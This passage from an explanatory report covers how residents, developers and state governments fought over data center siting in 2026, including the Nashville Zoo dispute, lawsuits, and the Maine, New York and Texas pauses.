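Opponents then look for each other, mostly online. Rebecca Gramdorf, who has a six-acre vegetable farm, read about the Hermantown project in a Duluth newspaper, found other opponents online and ordered 100 yard signs. Andy Cvengros, who helps lead the data center practice at the property firm JLL, told Levy that opponents had gone door to door, handed out shirts or put up signs in seven or eight of his recent deals. New groups can also get help from established ones. Rogelberg reports that Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the NAACP have backed a coalition of 500 groups.

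Opponents often start an online petition next, though it has no legal force. In Lawrence County, Tennessee, opponents of a data center had collected 2,855 signatures by late April 2026 to demand a public hearing and a vote. The organizer planned to take the signatures to the county commissioners, who could not vote on the project because the site was inside city limits. McCann (2026), in *Lawrence County Board of Commissioners Meeting this Week*, asked supporters to press the commissioners for safeguards on county land instead.

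A petition filed under a city charter or state election law is much more powerful because it can force a vote. Opponents in Trenton, Ohio, needed 128 valid signatures to put a data center ban on the November ballot and gathered more than 450, according to WYSU's *Trenton residents seek to put data center ban on November ballot* (2026). Election officials still had to check the signatures.

Residents have a right to speak at a public hearing, but officials are free to disagree with them, and the effect of a large turnout depends on the type of decision. A rezoning is usually a legislative act, like passing a local law, so a council can refuse one simply because voters don't want it. A special use permit is usually closer to a court case. Officials have to apply written standards to the evidence, and a judge may overturn a refusal based only on the number of objectors. An acoustic engineer's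 noise estimate may therefore help opponents more than a large turnout. In some states, the owners of enough neighboring land can also file a formal protest, which requires a rezoning to pass by more than a simple majority.

The planning commission's recommendation rarely decides whether a project is approved, as the reversals in Fort Worth and Santa Clara showed. But a negative recommendation gives elected officials a defensible reason to reject the project and gives opponents several more weeks to organize.

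### The elected vote

Opponents have the most influence just before an elected council votes. In Matthews, North Carolina, a Charlotte suburb, developers pulled a project from the council's October 2025 agenda after Mayor John Higdon told them it faced unanimous defeat. The project would have funded half the town's budget, and the developers had promised environmentally friendly features. Higdon told Levy that emails, texts and calls ran "999 to one against" and that everyone who voted for the project would have lost their seat.

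That ratio is a poor measure of opinion in Matthews, because people who object to a project are much more likely to write to the mayor than people who don't mind it. But the people who write are also more likely to vote in a low-turnout local election. Higdon's fear was reasonable, since voters in Festus, Missouri, ousted the council members who had approved a $6 billion data center.

A developer who expects to lose has good reasons to withdraw before the vote. Many zoning codes bar an owner from filing the same request again for about a year after a refusal, and withdrawing often avoids that wait. Withdrawing also leaves no recorded vote for opponents in the next town to cite. This probably helps explain why Data Center Watch's first report listed more withdrawals than refusals. Councils do refuse projects, though. Bryce Gustafson of the Citizens Action Coalition, an Indiana advocacy group,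 counted more than a dozen projects that had lost rezoning requests in that state.

Natelli Investments took longer to give up on its 250-megawatt campus in Wake County, North Carolina. The project needed a rezoning and an annexation, which brings land inside a town's limits and is often how a developer gets town water and sewer service. A council can usually refuse either one, so opponents had two chances to stop the project. Natelli withdrew both applications amid protests and changes to the zoning ordinance. No council voted the project down, and it's unclear whether one would have.

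### After an approval

Opponents who lose the vote can still sue, usually within a month or two. Judges generally consider whether officials followed the required procedure, not whether the data center is a good idea, and a small mistake can be enough to void an approval. In August 2025, a Virginia judge voided the rezoning for the PW Digital Gateway, the largest project in Data Center Watch's first report, because Prince William County had not properly advertised the public hearings. The developer QTS abandoned its part of the project less than a year later.

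Opponents can also challenge a project's environmental review. Minnesota law bars a government from giving final approval to a project until any required review is complete. A court that finds a review inadequate can therefore stop a project without ruling on its merits, and the city then has to redo the review. The Hermantown campus, which would be several times larger than the Mall of America, was on hold in January 2026 while opponents challenged the city's review. Its developer, Mortenson, which is building for a large company it hasn't named, said it was considering changes in response to public feedback. The city could still approve the same campus on the same site after a better review, but opponents would have gained time and a public account of the project's effects to use at the next hearing.

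In some places, residents can also overturn an approval by popular vote. Officials in Augusta Township, Michigan, rezoned more than 500 acres for a data center in 2025, and a citizens' group collected enough signatures to force a vote on the decision, Michigan Public (2025) reported. Michigan law suspends a township's rezoning until the vote, so the group delayed the project whether or not it went on to win.

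Miquel Vila of Data Center Watch told Rogelberg that opponents may rely less on town hall protests and more on lawyers.

### Why delay can be enough

Delay can end a project because several things a developer needs come with deadlines. The first to expire is often the option to buy the land. It lasts for a fixed period, and the owner can charge more to extend it or sell to someone else once it runs out. Utilities commonly ask for proof that a developer controls the site before they reserve power for it, so a developer who loses the option can also lose its place in the grid queue. A new request may wait years behind other customers.

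Lenders are reluctant to release construction money while a court could still void the rezoning, so even a weak lawsuit can hold up a loan. A developer that had borrowed $100 million at 9 percent for land, deposits and early equipment orders would pay $9 million in interest for each year of delay, with no rent coming in. The developer of a large campus could probably absorb that, but losing the tenant is a greater danger. A technology company that needs computing capacity in 2027 will lease it elsewhere if the building won't open until 2029.

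A neighborhood group loses much less by waiting. It has to pay its lawyers and keep its members interested for several years, which is hard but costs far less than $9 million.

Delay is less effective against a developer who owns the land outright or has no tenant yet. Some developers ask for more time themselves, as in Culpeper County. There doesn't seem to be any public count of projects that were abandoned because an option, a queue position or a loan expired. A developer who abandons a project for one of these reasons may tell the press only that market conditions have changed.

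Maxx Kossof of the Chicago developer The Missner Group told Levy that developers who fear a zoning defeat are considering selling their sites once they have secured power, which makes the land much more valuable. A new owner with more money or better local connections could then pursue the project.

### The Tennessee petition

The Nashville Zoo started the Tennessee petition in June 2026 to stop DC Blox, the company that shrank its project in Henrico County, Virginia, from building next door. *America's AI hunger has reached the Nashville Zoo* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the petition had more than 533,700 signatures by June 29. DC Blox planned a building of 69,000 square feet, a little larger than a football field, and later a second one of 261,000 square feet. The zoo, which keeps about 3,700 animals and breeds endangered clouded leopards, feared that the data center would harm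 its animals.

The country singer Brad Paisley promoted the petition in videos to his fans, and signatures surged. The number of signers equals about three quarters of Nashville's roughly 700,000 residents, including children, so many of them must live elsewhere. Paisley also objected to AI companies' use of musicians' work, which has little to do with this site if DC Blox is right that it would be a "digital connectivity hub" and not a large AI facility. The company also said that the area was already zoned for industry and that a much smaller data center had once stood on the property.

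TechSpot reported the share as more than a third of all Change.org signatures in the quarter, but the figure almost certainly refers only to petitions about data centers, which Data Center Watch tallies separately.

Even that reading implies a surprising jump in signatures on other data center petitions. If the zoo's petition was only slightly more than a third of the total, the others collected about a million signatures in the second quarter, over four times the roughly 235,000 that Data Center Watch counted for all data center petitions in the first. If the others had stayed at their first-quarter level, the zoo's share would have been about 69 percent, and "more than a third" would be an odd way to describe it. Data Center Watch may have compared the petition with signatures collected over a longer period. It wrote that the first quarter's signatures nearly matched those of the whole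 second half of 2025. If the other petitions held steady in the second quarter, the zoo's petition would make up a little over 40 percent of all signatures since July 2025. This is only a guess, and the underlying tally isn't public.

The signatures had no legal force, and the outcome of the dispute depended on when DC Blox had filed its plans. In late June, a lawyer for the company told the city's planning commission that the building was "vested", meaning it was far enough along under the existing rules that the city could no longer apply new ones to it. The commission had just backed two bills, one to create Nashville's first zoning rules for data centers and one to pause new projects until those rules were ready. The zoo had filed a zoning appeal against the company's permits.

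DC Blox bought the land in July for $23 million, even though city leaders were considering taking the property by eminent domain. At the end of that month, the council approved rules that don't allow a data center on the site. Focal News' *Nashville Data Center Moratorium Lifts as Court and Zoning Hearings Converge* (2026) reports that Joel Hargis, the city's zoning administrator, first classified the project as an office after early talks in March, then as a warehouse when he received floor plans on July 17. The site's zoning allowed both uses, and Hargis concluded that Tennessee law required the city to judge the application by the rules in force when the company filed it. Courtney Johnston, a council member, replied that the application was incomplete and that under this reasoning developers "could draw a snowman on a piece of paper" and claim a vested right.

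It isn't clear how complete the company's filings were. Its lawyer said in June that the company already had permits, but Focal News reported that it filed for them in July. Both could be true if the earlier permits covered only part of the work, which would also support Johnston's argument.

The Board of Zoning Appeals sided with the zoo on December 3, rejecting Hargis's reading. It ruled that DC Blox could not proceed under the old rules (Montesinos, 2026, *Nashville Zoo gets zoning victory in fight against proposed data center*). *Data Center Turned Away From Site Near Nashville Zoo* (Schiavo, 2026), in the trade publication Commercial Observer, treated the ruling as a refusal of the site. That is its practical effect for now, but DC Blox can still appeal in court (Elliott, *Data center planned for Nashville Zoo area faces setback*).

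The petition may have helped by pressuring the council, which passed the new rules within about two months of the petition's launch. But local governments across the country adopted a record number of moratoriums in June, mostly without a country star or a zoo involved, so Nashville might have acted anyway. The zoo also had advantages that most neighborhood groups lack. It had a land use attorney and could argue that the project would harm it directly, and two environmental organizations warned DC Blox that it could be liable under federal law if the data center disturbed endangered species.

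Data Center Watch discussed the petition in its second-quarter report but hasn't publicly identified any of the 45 projects it counted as stalled, so it's unclear whether this one is included. At the end of June, DC Blox still said that it was going to build, so the project might not yet have qualified as delayed. Counting it would have added little to the $68 billion total, which suggests that public attention is a poor guide to how much a project adds. At the $1,750 per square foot that Gutierrez used for Relae's list, the first building would be worth about $120 million and both buildings together about $580 million, less than 1 percent of the total.

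### Developers in court

When developers sue, they mostly argue that local officials exceeded their powers. Hill County, Texas, was among the first counties in the state to ban data center development in its rural areas. The ban was supposed to last one year, but a developer sued and the ban ended early, TechRadar reports. The county's position was weak because Texas counties have only the powers that the state gives them, and most have no general power to zone land. A Texas city would have been harder to defeat in court because it has zoning power.

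A lawsuit can quickly reverse a refusal, as happened in Saline Township, Michigan. The township board voted against a rezoning for a $16 billion campus in September 2025. The developer, Related Digital, sued within days, arguing that the township was illegally excluding a legitimate land use. The board settled within weeks. The project went ahead, and the developer agreed to pay about $14 million for local fire services, farmland preservation and other community purposes. The settlement is weak evidence of which side would have won, because a rural township with a couple of thousand residents can't easily afford a long case against a company planning to spend billions.

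In October 2026, a federal court largely dismissed DC Blox's lawsuit against Nashville's six-month moratorium, according to Akers in *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*. The company was still contesting the dismissal in December, even though the moratorium had just expired. Nashville has its own legal department and clear authority over zoning, which Hill County and Saline Township lacked in different ways.

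These three cases suggest that lawsuits work best against governments with little legal authority or little money. But they are the cases that reached the national or trade press, which probably covers a developer's victory more than a suit that a judge dismisses after a few months. The threat of a suit may matter more than the suits themselves, because a county attorney's warning about legal costs can change a board's vote before anyone files. Such advice is usually confidential, so it leaves little evidence.

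TechRadar also mentions reports that private intelligence firms sell companies dossiers on critics of AI and data centers. It gives no example of a dossier affecting a decision, and residents who discovered one would probably trust the developer even less.

### Smaller plans and payments

Developers can also offer opponents part of what they want. Praino (2026) reported in *Nashville Zoo Rejects DC Blox Data Center MOU* that DC Blox offered in July 2026 to drop its Nashville expansion and give the zoo part of the land the company had just bought. Dropping the larger building would have removed nearly 80 percent of the planned floor space. The zoo refused. It already had an appeal pending, and the council was about to ban data centers on the site, so the zoo had little reason to settle for a smaller one.

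A similar offer seems to have gone better in East Whiteland, Pennsylvania, where the developer cut its plan by 12 percent and continued. Timing may explain the difference. Opponents value a concession more while they still expect to lose, and DC Blox made its offer after half a million people had signed the petition.

Developers' financial offers have had mixed results. Tax revenue equal to half of the budget didn't save the project in Matthews, and a volunteer fire department in Oklahoma turned down $250,000 from Google. In Saline Township, the payments were part of a legal settlement, and the board had already decided to stop fighting. The payments may have made the settlement easier to defend, but the board more likely settled because of the lawsuit.

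The weakness of payments is that they often go to people who don't live with the noise. Tax revenue goes to the whole town, but the turbines and fans bother a few dozen households, who have the strongest reason to attend every hearing. A developer could instead buy the nearest homes or pay their owners directly. This costs little compared with a campus worth billions, but there is little public evidence on how often it happens or whether it works.

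### Pledges and open houses

The largest technology companies have also made national promises. Microsoft pledged in January 2026 to pay enough for electricity that its data centers don't raise other customers' bills, to replenish more water than it uses, and not to ask for local property tax breaks. Three months earlier, it had listed "community opposition, local moratoriums, and hyper-local dissent" among its business risks in a securities filing quoted by Levy.

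A pledge of this kind is hard for a town to enforce by itself. State regulators approve the rates of most large utilities, and a company can pay its full bill while other customers still help pay for new power plants. The promise is firmer if it is written into an electricity contract or into a development agreement that the town can enforce in court. Similarly, a noise limit at the property line, with a fine for each violation, would protect residents better than a general commitment to be a good neighbor.

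Developers also hold open houses, as Amazon did in Burbank, Washington, in August 2026. These suit the company better than a public hearing because staff typically talk to residents one at a time and no official votes, so an angry speaker can't win over a crowd. Residents can still get useful answers about cooling or traffic, particularly if engineers attend. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association, told Levy that the industry was discussing how to engage communities better. The industry's allies advise developers to start earlier, emphasize economic benefits and support local causes.

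The anger over secrecy in Hermantown suggests that developers should start outreach earlier, but there seems to be no published comparison of projects with and without early outreach. A simple comparison could mislead. Developers may hold the most open houses where they expect the most trouble, so outreach could appear to cause defeats even if it helps. Or developers who engage early may have better sites, which could make outreach appear to help even if it doesn't. A fairer test would compare similar projects by the same developer, some announced before the land deal and some after.

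### Election spending

The AI industry has put far more visible money into federal and state elections than into races for the county and town offices that decide most rezonings. Its best-known fund, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The fund supports candidates who favor light regulation of AI, so data center siting is at most a secondary concern.

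A small part of that sum could dominate almost any county board election. Spending it there could also backfire, because opponents already accuse developers of buying influence, and a candidate funded by a technology company would be easy to attack. There is no public evidence that industry spending has changed the result of a local siting vote. The state races may matter more, since a legislature can take siting decisions away from counties.

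## What rules have states made on siting, electricity and water?

Data Center Watch counted 30 statehouses that introduced or adopted measures in the second quarter of 2026, a total that includes both bills and laws. Governors in at least 12 states signed a data center law in that quarter, and public records show a weaker step in another 11.

The 12 states come from *State-level data center acts 2026* (2026), a register by the financial news service Debtwire. It lists 30 laws that governors in 16 states had signed by June 14. (The match with the total of 30 states is a coincidence.) Governors signed 23 of the laws on or after April 1. Indiana, South Dakota, Utah and West Virginia signed all of theirs in March, before the second quarter began, which leaves 12 states. The weaker steps come from Debtwire's *Data center moratorium threats, incentive pullbacks, energy costs* (2026) and the North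 Dakota Legislative Council's survey for lawmakers, *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development* (2026).

| Strongest known step, April–June 2026 | States |
|---|---|
| Governor signed a law (12) | Alabama, Arizona, Florida, Idaho, Maine, Maryland, Nebraska, Oklahoma, Oregon, Tennessee, Virginia, Washington |
| Legislature passed a bill that hadn't become law by July (3) | Delaware, New York, Vermont |
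| Governor issued an order, standards or recommendations (7) | Illinois, New Jersey, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Texas, Utah, Wyoming |
| Lawmaker introduced a bill (1) | Michigan |

Vermont's place in the table is inferred, because neither source dates its bill. The other seven of the 30 states probably had only a new bill, which is a low threshold, since legislators in 46 states had filed at least one by mid-June. Of the 23 identified states, 18 had measures on siting, electricity or water. Oregon, Washington and Ohio acted on taxes instead, and Delaware and Michigan acted on secrecy.

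Counts of state data center bills vary. Debtwire found around 200 by mid-June, fewer than Data Center Watch reported for the first six weeks of the year. The Washington Post found at least 375 by just after midyear, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *How The Data Center Backlash Is Growing In U.S. Statehouses* (2026). *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) gives the broadest count, 473 bills, including some from sessions that began in early 2025. By the end of July, 47 of the 473 had passed. Sixteen of those put new regulations on data centers, nine cut back tax incentives, and twelve involved collecting data or ordering a study.

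### Where data centers may go

State legislatures have mostly left siting to cities and counties. South Dakota's SB 135, signed on March 24, bars the state from preempting local rules that limit or ban data centers, although a later legislature could repeal the law. Florida's SB 484, signed on May 7, confirms that local governments can refuse large data centers or set stricter standards for them.

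In Virginia, HB 153 and its identical companion SB 94, signed on April 13, say that a county or city must require a noise study before it approves a rezoning or special permit for a very large power user. Debtwire defines that as a user of 100 megawatts or more. The study must cover homes and schools within 500 feet of the property line. The locality may also ask about effects on water, farmland, parks, historic sites and forest. An approved site can expand by up to 100 megawatts without a new study.

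The Virginia law sets no noise limit, so a county can still approve a loud project after reading the study. It also doesn't apply to by-right projects. Another Virginia law, HB 507, covers air pollution. For applications from July 1, 2026, it bars the state from issuing an air permit to a data center unless its backup generators are as clean as engines that meet Tier 4, the toughest federal standard for diesel engines.

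### Who pays for the grid

Ten of the 30 laws in Debtwire's register mainly aim to protect other customers from data centers' electricity costs, which is more than the number that deal with water or taxes. These laws usually rely on a large-load tariff, which separates the biggest customers' costs from everyone else's and typically requires those large customers to sign long contracts, pay for a minimum amount of power and cover the cost of leaving early.

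South Dakota's SB 135 requires data centers with a peak demand of 10 megawatts or more to reimburse the utility for all the costs of serving them, even if they later leave or use much less power. NCEL (2026), an association of environmentally minded state legislators, notes that the requirement also covers projects that stop before they are finished. A second law signed the same day, HB 1038, allows the state's utilities commission to charge data centers for "actual costs".

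South Dakota's rule on leaving early matters because grid equipment lasts longer than many companies plan to use it. Suppose a utility spends $200 million on a substation and lines for one campus and plans to recover the money evenly over 40 years, at $5 million a year. If the campus closes after five years, the utility still has $175 million to recover. Spread over 500,000 other customers, that is $350 each, before interest. Under the rule, the data center owes the $175 million instead.

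Oklahoma's HB 2992 requires large customers to pay their full cost of service and sign contracts of at least ten years. In the same example, a ten-year contract with no exit fee would recover only $50 million, so a long contract protects other customers less than a requirement to pay any remaining costs.

These laws apply to projects starting at 10 megawatts in South Dakota, 75 in Oklahoma and 150 in Alabama, so a 100-megawatt campus would be covered in the first two states but not in Alabama. A high threshold gives developers a reason to split one campus into several smaller customers, unless the law combines the demand of neighboring sites with the same owner.

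A data center that pays for its own substation can still raise the price of power for everyone else, as happened in PJM's capacity auctions. Virginia's SB 253 and HB 1393, signed on May 14, partly address this by directing Dominion Energy to propose that large customers pay certain capacity costs. The proposal must cover customers of at least 25 megawatts whose average use is at least 75 percent of their peak, which describes most big data centers and few other businesses. The law requires only a proposal, in rate cases between 2027 and 2033, and state regulators will decide how much of the cost to shift to these customers.

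Before raising rates, a Tennessee utility must publish a written finding that data centers didn't cause the increase. That may be hard to do honestly, because a utility that builds a power plant for general growth can't easily tell which customer made it necessary.

### Water

States have regulated water less than electricity. Five laws in Debtwire's register deal mainly with water or the environment. Idaho's HB 895, signed on April 2, requires new data centers either to use a cooling system that doesn't consume water or to get their water from a city, water district or sewer system. The bill's statement of purpose includes no minimum size for the data centers covered.

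The exception for city water is large enough that an Idaho data center could use as great a share of a town's water as Google's did in The Dalles and still comply by buying it from the city. The law therefore protects farmers and other holders of water rights better than it protects a small town's other water customers.

Other states require only disclosure. Utah's HB 76, signed on March 23, makes operators of certain large data centers report on water before construction and every year afterward. Virginia's HB 496 and SB 553, which take effect in January 2027, require water suppliers to report how much drinking water and reclaimed water they deliver each month to data centers with state air permits. The permit is a practical threshold because large banks of backup generators need one. Utah's rule is probably more useful to opponents of a new project, because the first report comes before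 construction.

### Tax breaks

At least 38 states offer tax incentives specifically for data centers, according to the North Dakota survey, and lawmakers in at least 28 proposed changes to them in 2026. The most common incentive is an exemption from sales tax on servers and other equipment. At a 6 percent tax rate, the exemption saves a company $60 million on $1 billion of servers, and it saves that much again each time the company replaces them.

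Arizona's new budget, signed on June 13, closes its program to new data centers from July 1, 2026, through June 30, 2029. Oregon barred new data centers from the local property tax breaks it offers through standard enterprise zones, and Washington removed an exemption for replacement equipment. All three laws fall within the second quarter, as do two governors' decisions. Mike DeWine of Ohio, a Republican, paused new exemption requests on May 27. JB Pritzker, a Democrat, announced on June 5 that Illinois would stop making new incentive agreements for two years from July.

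By September, Virginia had gone further by enacting what the law firm McGuireWoods (2026) calls the first electricity use tax on data centers. Bernard's count shows a shift away from incentives. Only two of the 47 measures increased them, and both date from April 2025.

Ending a tax break saves the state money on any project that would have come anyway. It doesn't forbid anything, and its effect on construction is as hard to estimate as the cost per job in Virginia.

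### Secrecy

Bills against nondisclosure agreements have mostly failed. The North Dakota survey lists nine states where they stalled, including Georgia, Illinois and Minnesota. On June 24, Delaware's legislature passed SB 312, which would bar state agencies, counties and municipalities from signing agreements that hide information about large data centers from the public. The bill was awaiting the governor's signature in July. Bills pending in Michigan and Ohio would fine officials up to $1,000, which is small compared with what a developer has at stake.

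Florida's SB 484 is already law, but it is much weaker. Local governments can withhold their agreements with data center developers for 12 months before they must disclose them, and a council could easily vote within that time.

Oklahoma requires electricity customers of 75 megawatts or more to notify adjoining landowners, county commissioners and state regulators within 60 days of acquiring land. If taking an option to buy doesn't count as acquiring land, neighbors could get the notice after the most important decision.

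### Maine's vetoed pause

No state legislature had enacted a statewide moratorium by mid-June. Maine came closest early in the year. Its bill, LD 307, would have barred all state agencies and municipalities from accepting applications or issuing permits for data centers with loads of 20 megawatts or more until November 1, 2027. The text, in the Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*, contained no exemptions and would also have created a council to study data centers and recommend laws.

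The Maine Legislature considered a version with exemptions but chose a stricter one. *Committee Amendment "B" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307* would have let the Public Utilities Commission exempt a developer that already controlled its site and had grid capacity available without upgrades at other customers' expense. The developer would also have had to show that it could finance the project and that the data center wouldn't seriously affect local water. The commission would have added together the demand of neighboring parcels under the same owner, so splitting up a campus wouldn't have reduced the demand it counted.

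The Maine House gave the bill final approval on April 14 by 79 votes to 62, according to LegiScan's *ME LD307* (2026), and the Senate followed the same day by 21 to 13. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it on April 24. In her veto letter (Maine Governor's Office, 2026), Mills called a moratorium "appropriate" but objected that the bill would stop a $550 million data center at a former paper mill in the town of Jay. The mill made up about 22 percent of the town's tax base when it closed in 2023, and the data center's developers expected to create at least 100 permanent jobs. Local officials had asked for an exemption, and Mills wrote that she would have signed the bill if it had included one.

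On April 29, the House tried to override the veto but fell 20 votes short of the required two-thirds majority. The Maine House of Representatives' *Roll Call No. 828V* (2026) records 72 votes in favor and 65 against, with 92 needed. If all 13 absent members had voted yes, the total would have been 85, still short of the 100 needed with 150 members voting.

This contradicts Data Center Watch's report on the first quarter, which said Maine came "within one House vote" of a statewide ban. None of the House's recorded votes on passing the bill was that close either. The phrase might mean that only one more round of House voting remained, but an override would also have needed two thirds of the Senate. "Ban" is also too strong a word for a moratorium. The final votes and the veto took place in April, so they belong to the second quarter.

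Kail reports in *Maine Legislature fails to reverse Janet Mills' veto of data center ban* that the Senate voted 20–11 to sustain the veto. But LegiScan's history shows no such vote and marks the bill dead after the House vote.

Mills did sign LD 713, which excludes data centers that open on or after August 1, 2026, from two state business tax programs. Jay's project was still seeking permits in November, so it won't qualify for those tax breaks even though Mills saved it from the pause. On the day the override failed, she also created an advisory council by executive order. The Maine Governor's Office's *Executive Order 5* (2026) requires the council to report by January 29, 2027.

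In early December 2026, Maine had no pause in force, but stricter rules looked likely. A state advisory council's draft report, now open for public comment, calls for thorough protections (Budion, 2026, *In draft report, advisory council says Maine needs thorough protections*). The recommended rules would remove several incentives that developers often seek (Shepherd, 2026, *What Maine's proposed data center rules would do*). The project in Jay may also have lost its most important supporter. Its owner applied for state permits in November, and a day later Governor-elect Hannah Pingree said that Jay shouldn't be a "testing ground" (Valigra, 2026, *Hannah Pingree says Jay shouldn't be data center 'testing ground'*).

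### New York's order

New York became the first state to impose a statewide pause on large data centers on July 14, when Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed Executive Order 62. The order suspends state environmental permits for up to a year for data centers that "consume or can consume" at least 50 megawatts, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state* (2026). Because the threshold includes power a facility could draw, a developer can't avoid the order by promising to run a 60-megawatt building at 45. Manufacturing, research, education and health care are exempt, according to the Rockland County Business Journal's *Governor Hochul Signs Executive Order Imposing One-Year Moratorium On Large Data Centers*.

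During the pause, New York's Department of Public Service must prepare a generic environmental impact statement, a single study of the general effects of data centers. Later projects could then rely on the same study and standards. By May, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to the state's grid, including more than 8 gigawatts requested in 2025.

Hochul's order is narrower than a bill that the legislature had already passed. On June 4, both chambers approved a one-year moratorium on state permits for data centers above 20 megawatts, by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly. A 40-megawatt data center would have to wait under that bill but can proceed under the order. The moratorium in the original bill would have lasted three years, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud*. The passed bill would also require developers to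 hold a public hearing in the host community, with 30 days' notice, and to disclose the project's expected energy and water use.

The bill was still awaiting Hochul's decision on September 2 (Hughes, 2026, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*). The order will last until July 2027 unless the state ends it sooner. Only the legislature's vote took place in the second quarter.

### Texas stops its queue

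In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, acted through grid connections rather than permits. On August 3, he ordered an audit of every data center seeking a connection through the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid. No project in the queue may advance until the audit is complete, and any that fails to meet the requirements "will be denied connection to the Texas grid" (Texas Governor's Office, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026).

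According to Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections*, the audit covers each project's owners, public subsidies, water source, cooling method and effects on the community, and how much of its power it will generate itself. Data centers already in operation aren't affected. A campus that generates all its own power and never connects to the grid would presumably be unaffected too.

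Texas's pause affects far more projects than New York's. Casper (2026), in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*, reported that more than 1,800 projects were seeking connections. Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) put the requests at 474 gigawatts, about 90 percent of it for data centers. The data center share is about 427 gigawatts, more than twice what Deloitte projects for the whole country in about a decade. Many of the requests must therefore be speculative or duplicates, and an audit that removed them could speed up connections for the serious projects.

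The governor's order gave no deadline, however. ERCOT had planned to tell developers on August 7 how it would classify their requests in Batch Zero, its first round of grouped studies, but it suspended those notices (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). Seyfarth warned developers in *Texas Pauses Pending Data Center Grid Interconnections for Project-by-Project Audit* (2026) that timing was the immediate problem. It's unclear whether regulators had finished the audit by early December.

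The pause came in the third quarter, but Abbott had taken steps toward it in the second. On June 10, he published recommendations for the 2027 legislature, and he also told the state's utility commission to write rules that would make data centers pay for all the electric infrastructure they need.

| | Maine | New York | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Bill, vetoed April 24 | Executive order, July 14 | Governor's directive, August 3 |
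| Size covered | 20 MW or more | 50 MW or more | All data centers in ERCOT's queue |
| What stops | State and local permits | State environmental permits | New grid connections |
| Duration | Until November 1, 2027 | Up to one year | Until the audit is complete |
| Exemptions | None | Manufacturing, research, education, health care | Data centers already operating |
| Status in early December | Dead since April 29 | In force | End date unclear |

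Neither of the pauses that took effect can have contributed to the 45 stalled projects in the second quarter, but they could greatly distort the third-quarter count. Data Center Watch's next total could run to well over 1,000 if it treats every project in the Texas queue as delayed, but leaving those projects out would omit the year's largest interruption. A governor's audit isn't quite local opposition, but Data Center Watch has listed state action among the causes of stalled projects before.

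### Should the state decide?

The best argument for state rules is that many of a data center's effects cross county lines. A county that approves a campus collects the property tax, while customers across the utility's territory may share the cost of the power plants that supply it. Counties also have an incentive to compete for the tax revenue by asking developers for less, and a small town rarely employs anyone who can check a developer's figures on water or grid costs. Melanie Sachs, the Democratic legislator who sponsored Maine's bill to pause data centers, argued that the governor's veto protected one project at the possible expense of "all ratepayers", according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*.

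Jay illustrates a drawback of a uniform rule. The town had worked for two years to replace a closed mill, and its industrial site already had power and water, but the pause would have treated its project like a campus on farmland that neighbors were fighting. An exemption process like the one in the rejected amendment could have addressed this, but it would have cost about $200,000 for outside consultants, and every developer in the state would have had a reason to apply.

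Vermont's governor, Phil Scott, vetoed his state's bill, HB 727, for a different reason, arguing that existing regulations already dealt with the concerns. This argument is stronger for water and air, where states have required permits for decades, than for electricity costs, where many states had no rules written for customers of this size.

A pause also moves some projects to other states, and whether that protects residents from higher electricity prices depends on the grid. Maine shares a wholesale power market with the rest of New England. If a data center moved from Maine to New Hampshire, it would add the same demand to that market, and Maine's households would be exposed to much of the price increase without any of the tax revenue. New York and Texas have their own grid operators, so a project that leaves either state takes most of its demand with it. Local effects such as noise and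 water use move with the project in every case.

Supporters of the Texas pause say it has already changed how developers behave. Abbott's press secretary said data centers across the state had announced "full compliance" with the governor's standards, according to The Daily Signal's *Data Center Backlash Brings Thousands of Projects to a Screeching Halt*. But announcing compliance is easy, and developers waiting for a connection have an obvious reason to do it. A critic in the same article argued that Texas could instead have required data centers to bring their own power. That would have avoided freezing projects that already planned to do so, but it would also have encouraged more of the on-site gas turbines that neighbors complain about.

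Bernard, who tracks bills for an environmental justice group, doubts that most of the new state laws will slow construction much, because studies, modest regulations and smaller tax breaks matter little to technology companies compared with their need for computing power. That seems right for the laws signed in the second quarter, most of which determine who pays for a data center. Companies that expect large profits from AI can afford to pay. These laws could therefore make data centers more acceptable to the public without reducing how many get built.

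### Washington's role

No federal law overrides the states' rules on data centers. The Trump administration has issued executive orders to speed up permits and environmental reviews, but MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, says the orders don't displace state authority over land use, zoning or utilities. An executive order directs federal agencies and can't by itself cancel a county's zoning decision or a utility commission's tariff.

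The administration has also promoted a voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which companies promise to cover the energy costs of their data centers. So far the pledge seems to have either encouraged state action or had no effect on it, though it could discourage action if legislators decided that the promise was enough. MultiState counted 27 states advancing bills to make developers pay their energy costs and report their use. Bernard argues that the pledge gave Republicans in Congress political cover to support similar limits, because the White House had already endorsed the principle.

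Congress has considered both tighter and looser rules but has passed none. Bernard found 43 data center bills in Congress, 14 of which proposed new regulations. The strictest, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would impose a national moratorium until Congress adopted comprehensive AI safety laws and labor protections. Congress could also override state rules, since data centers serve customers across state lines. But members would have to take decisions away from their own states' officials while most voters in both parties want fewer new data centers.

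## What are counties, towns and voters deciding?

Most counties, towns and voters that have taken up the question are choosing to slow data center development or keep data centers out. Nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed a moratorium or a ban by October 7, 2026, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). Voters favored tighter limits in 46 of the 47 local measures they had decided by November 4, according to Greenwood's *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (2026), which takes those figures from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections.

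### How a local moratorium works

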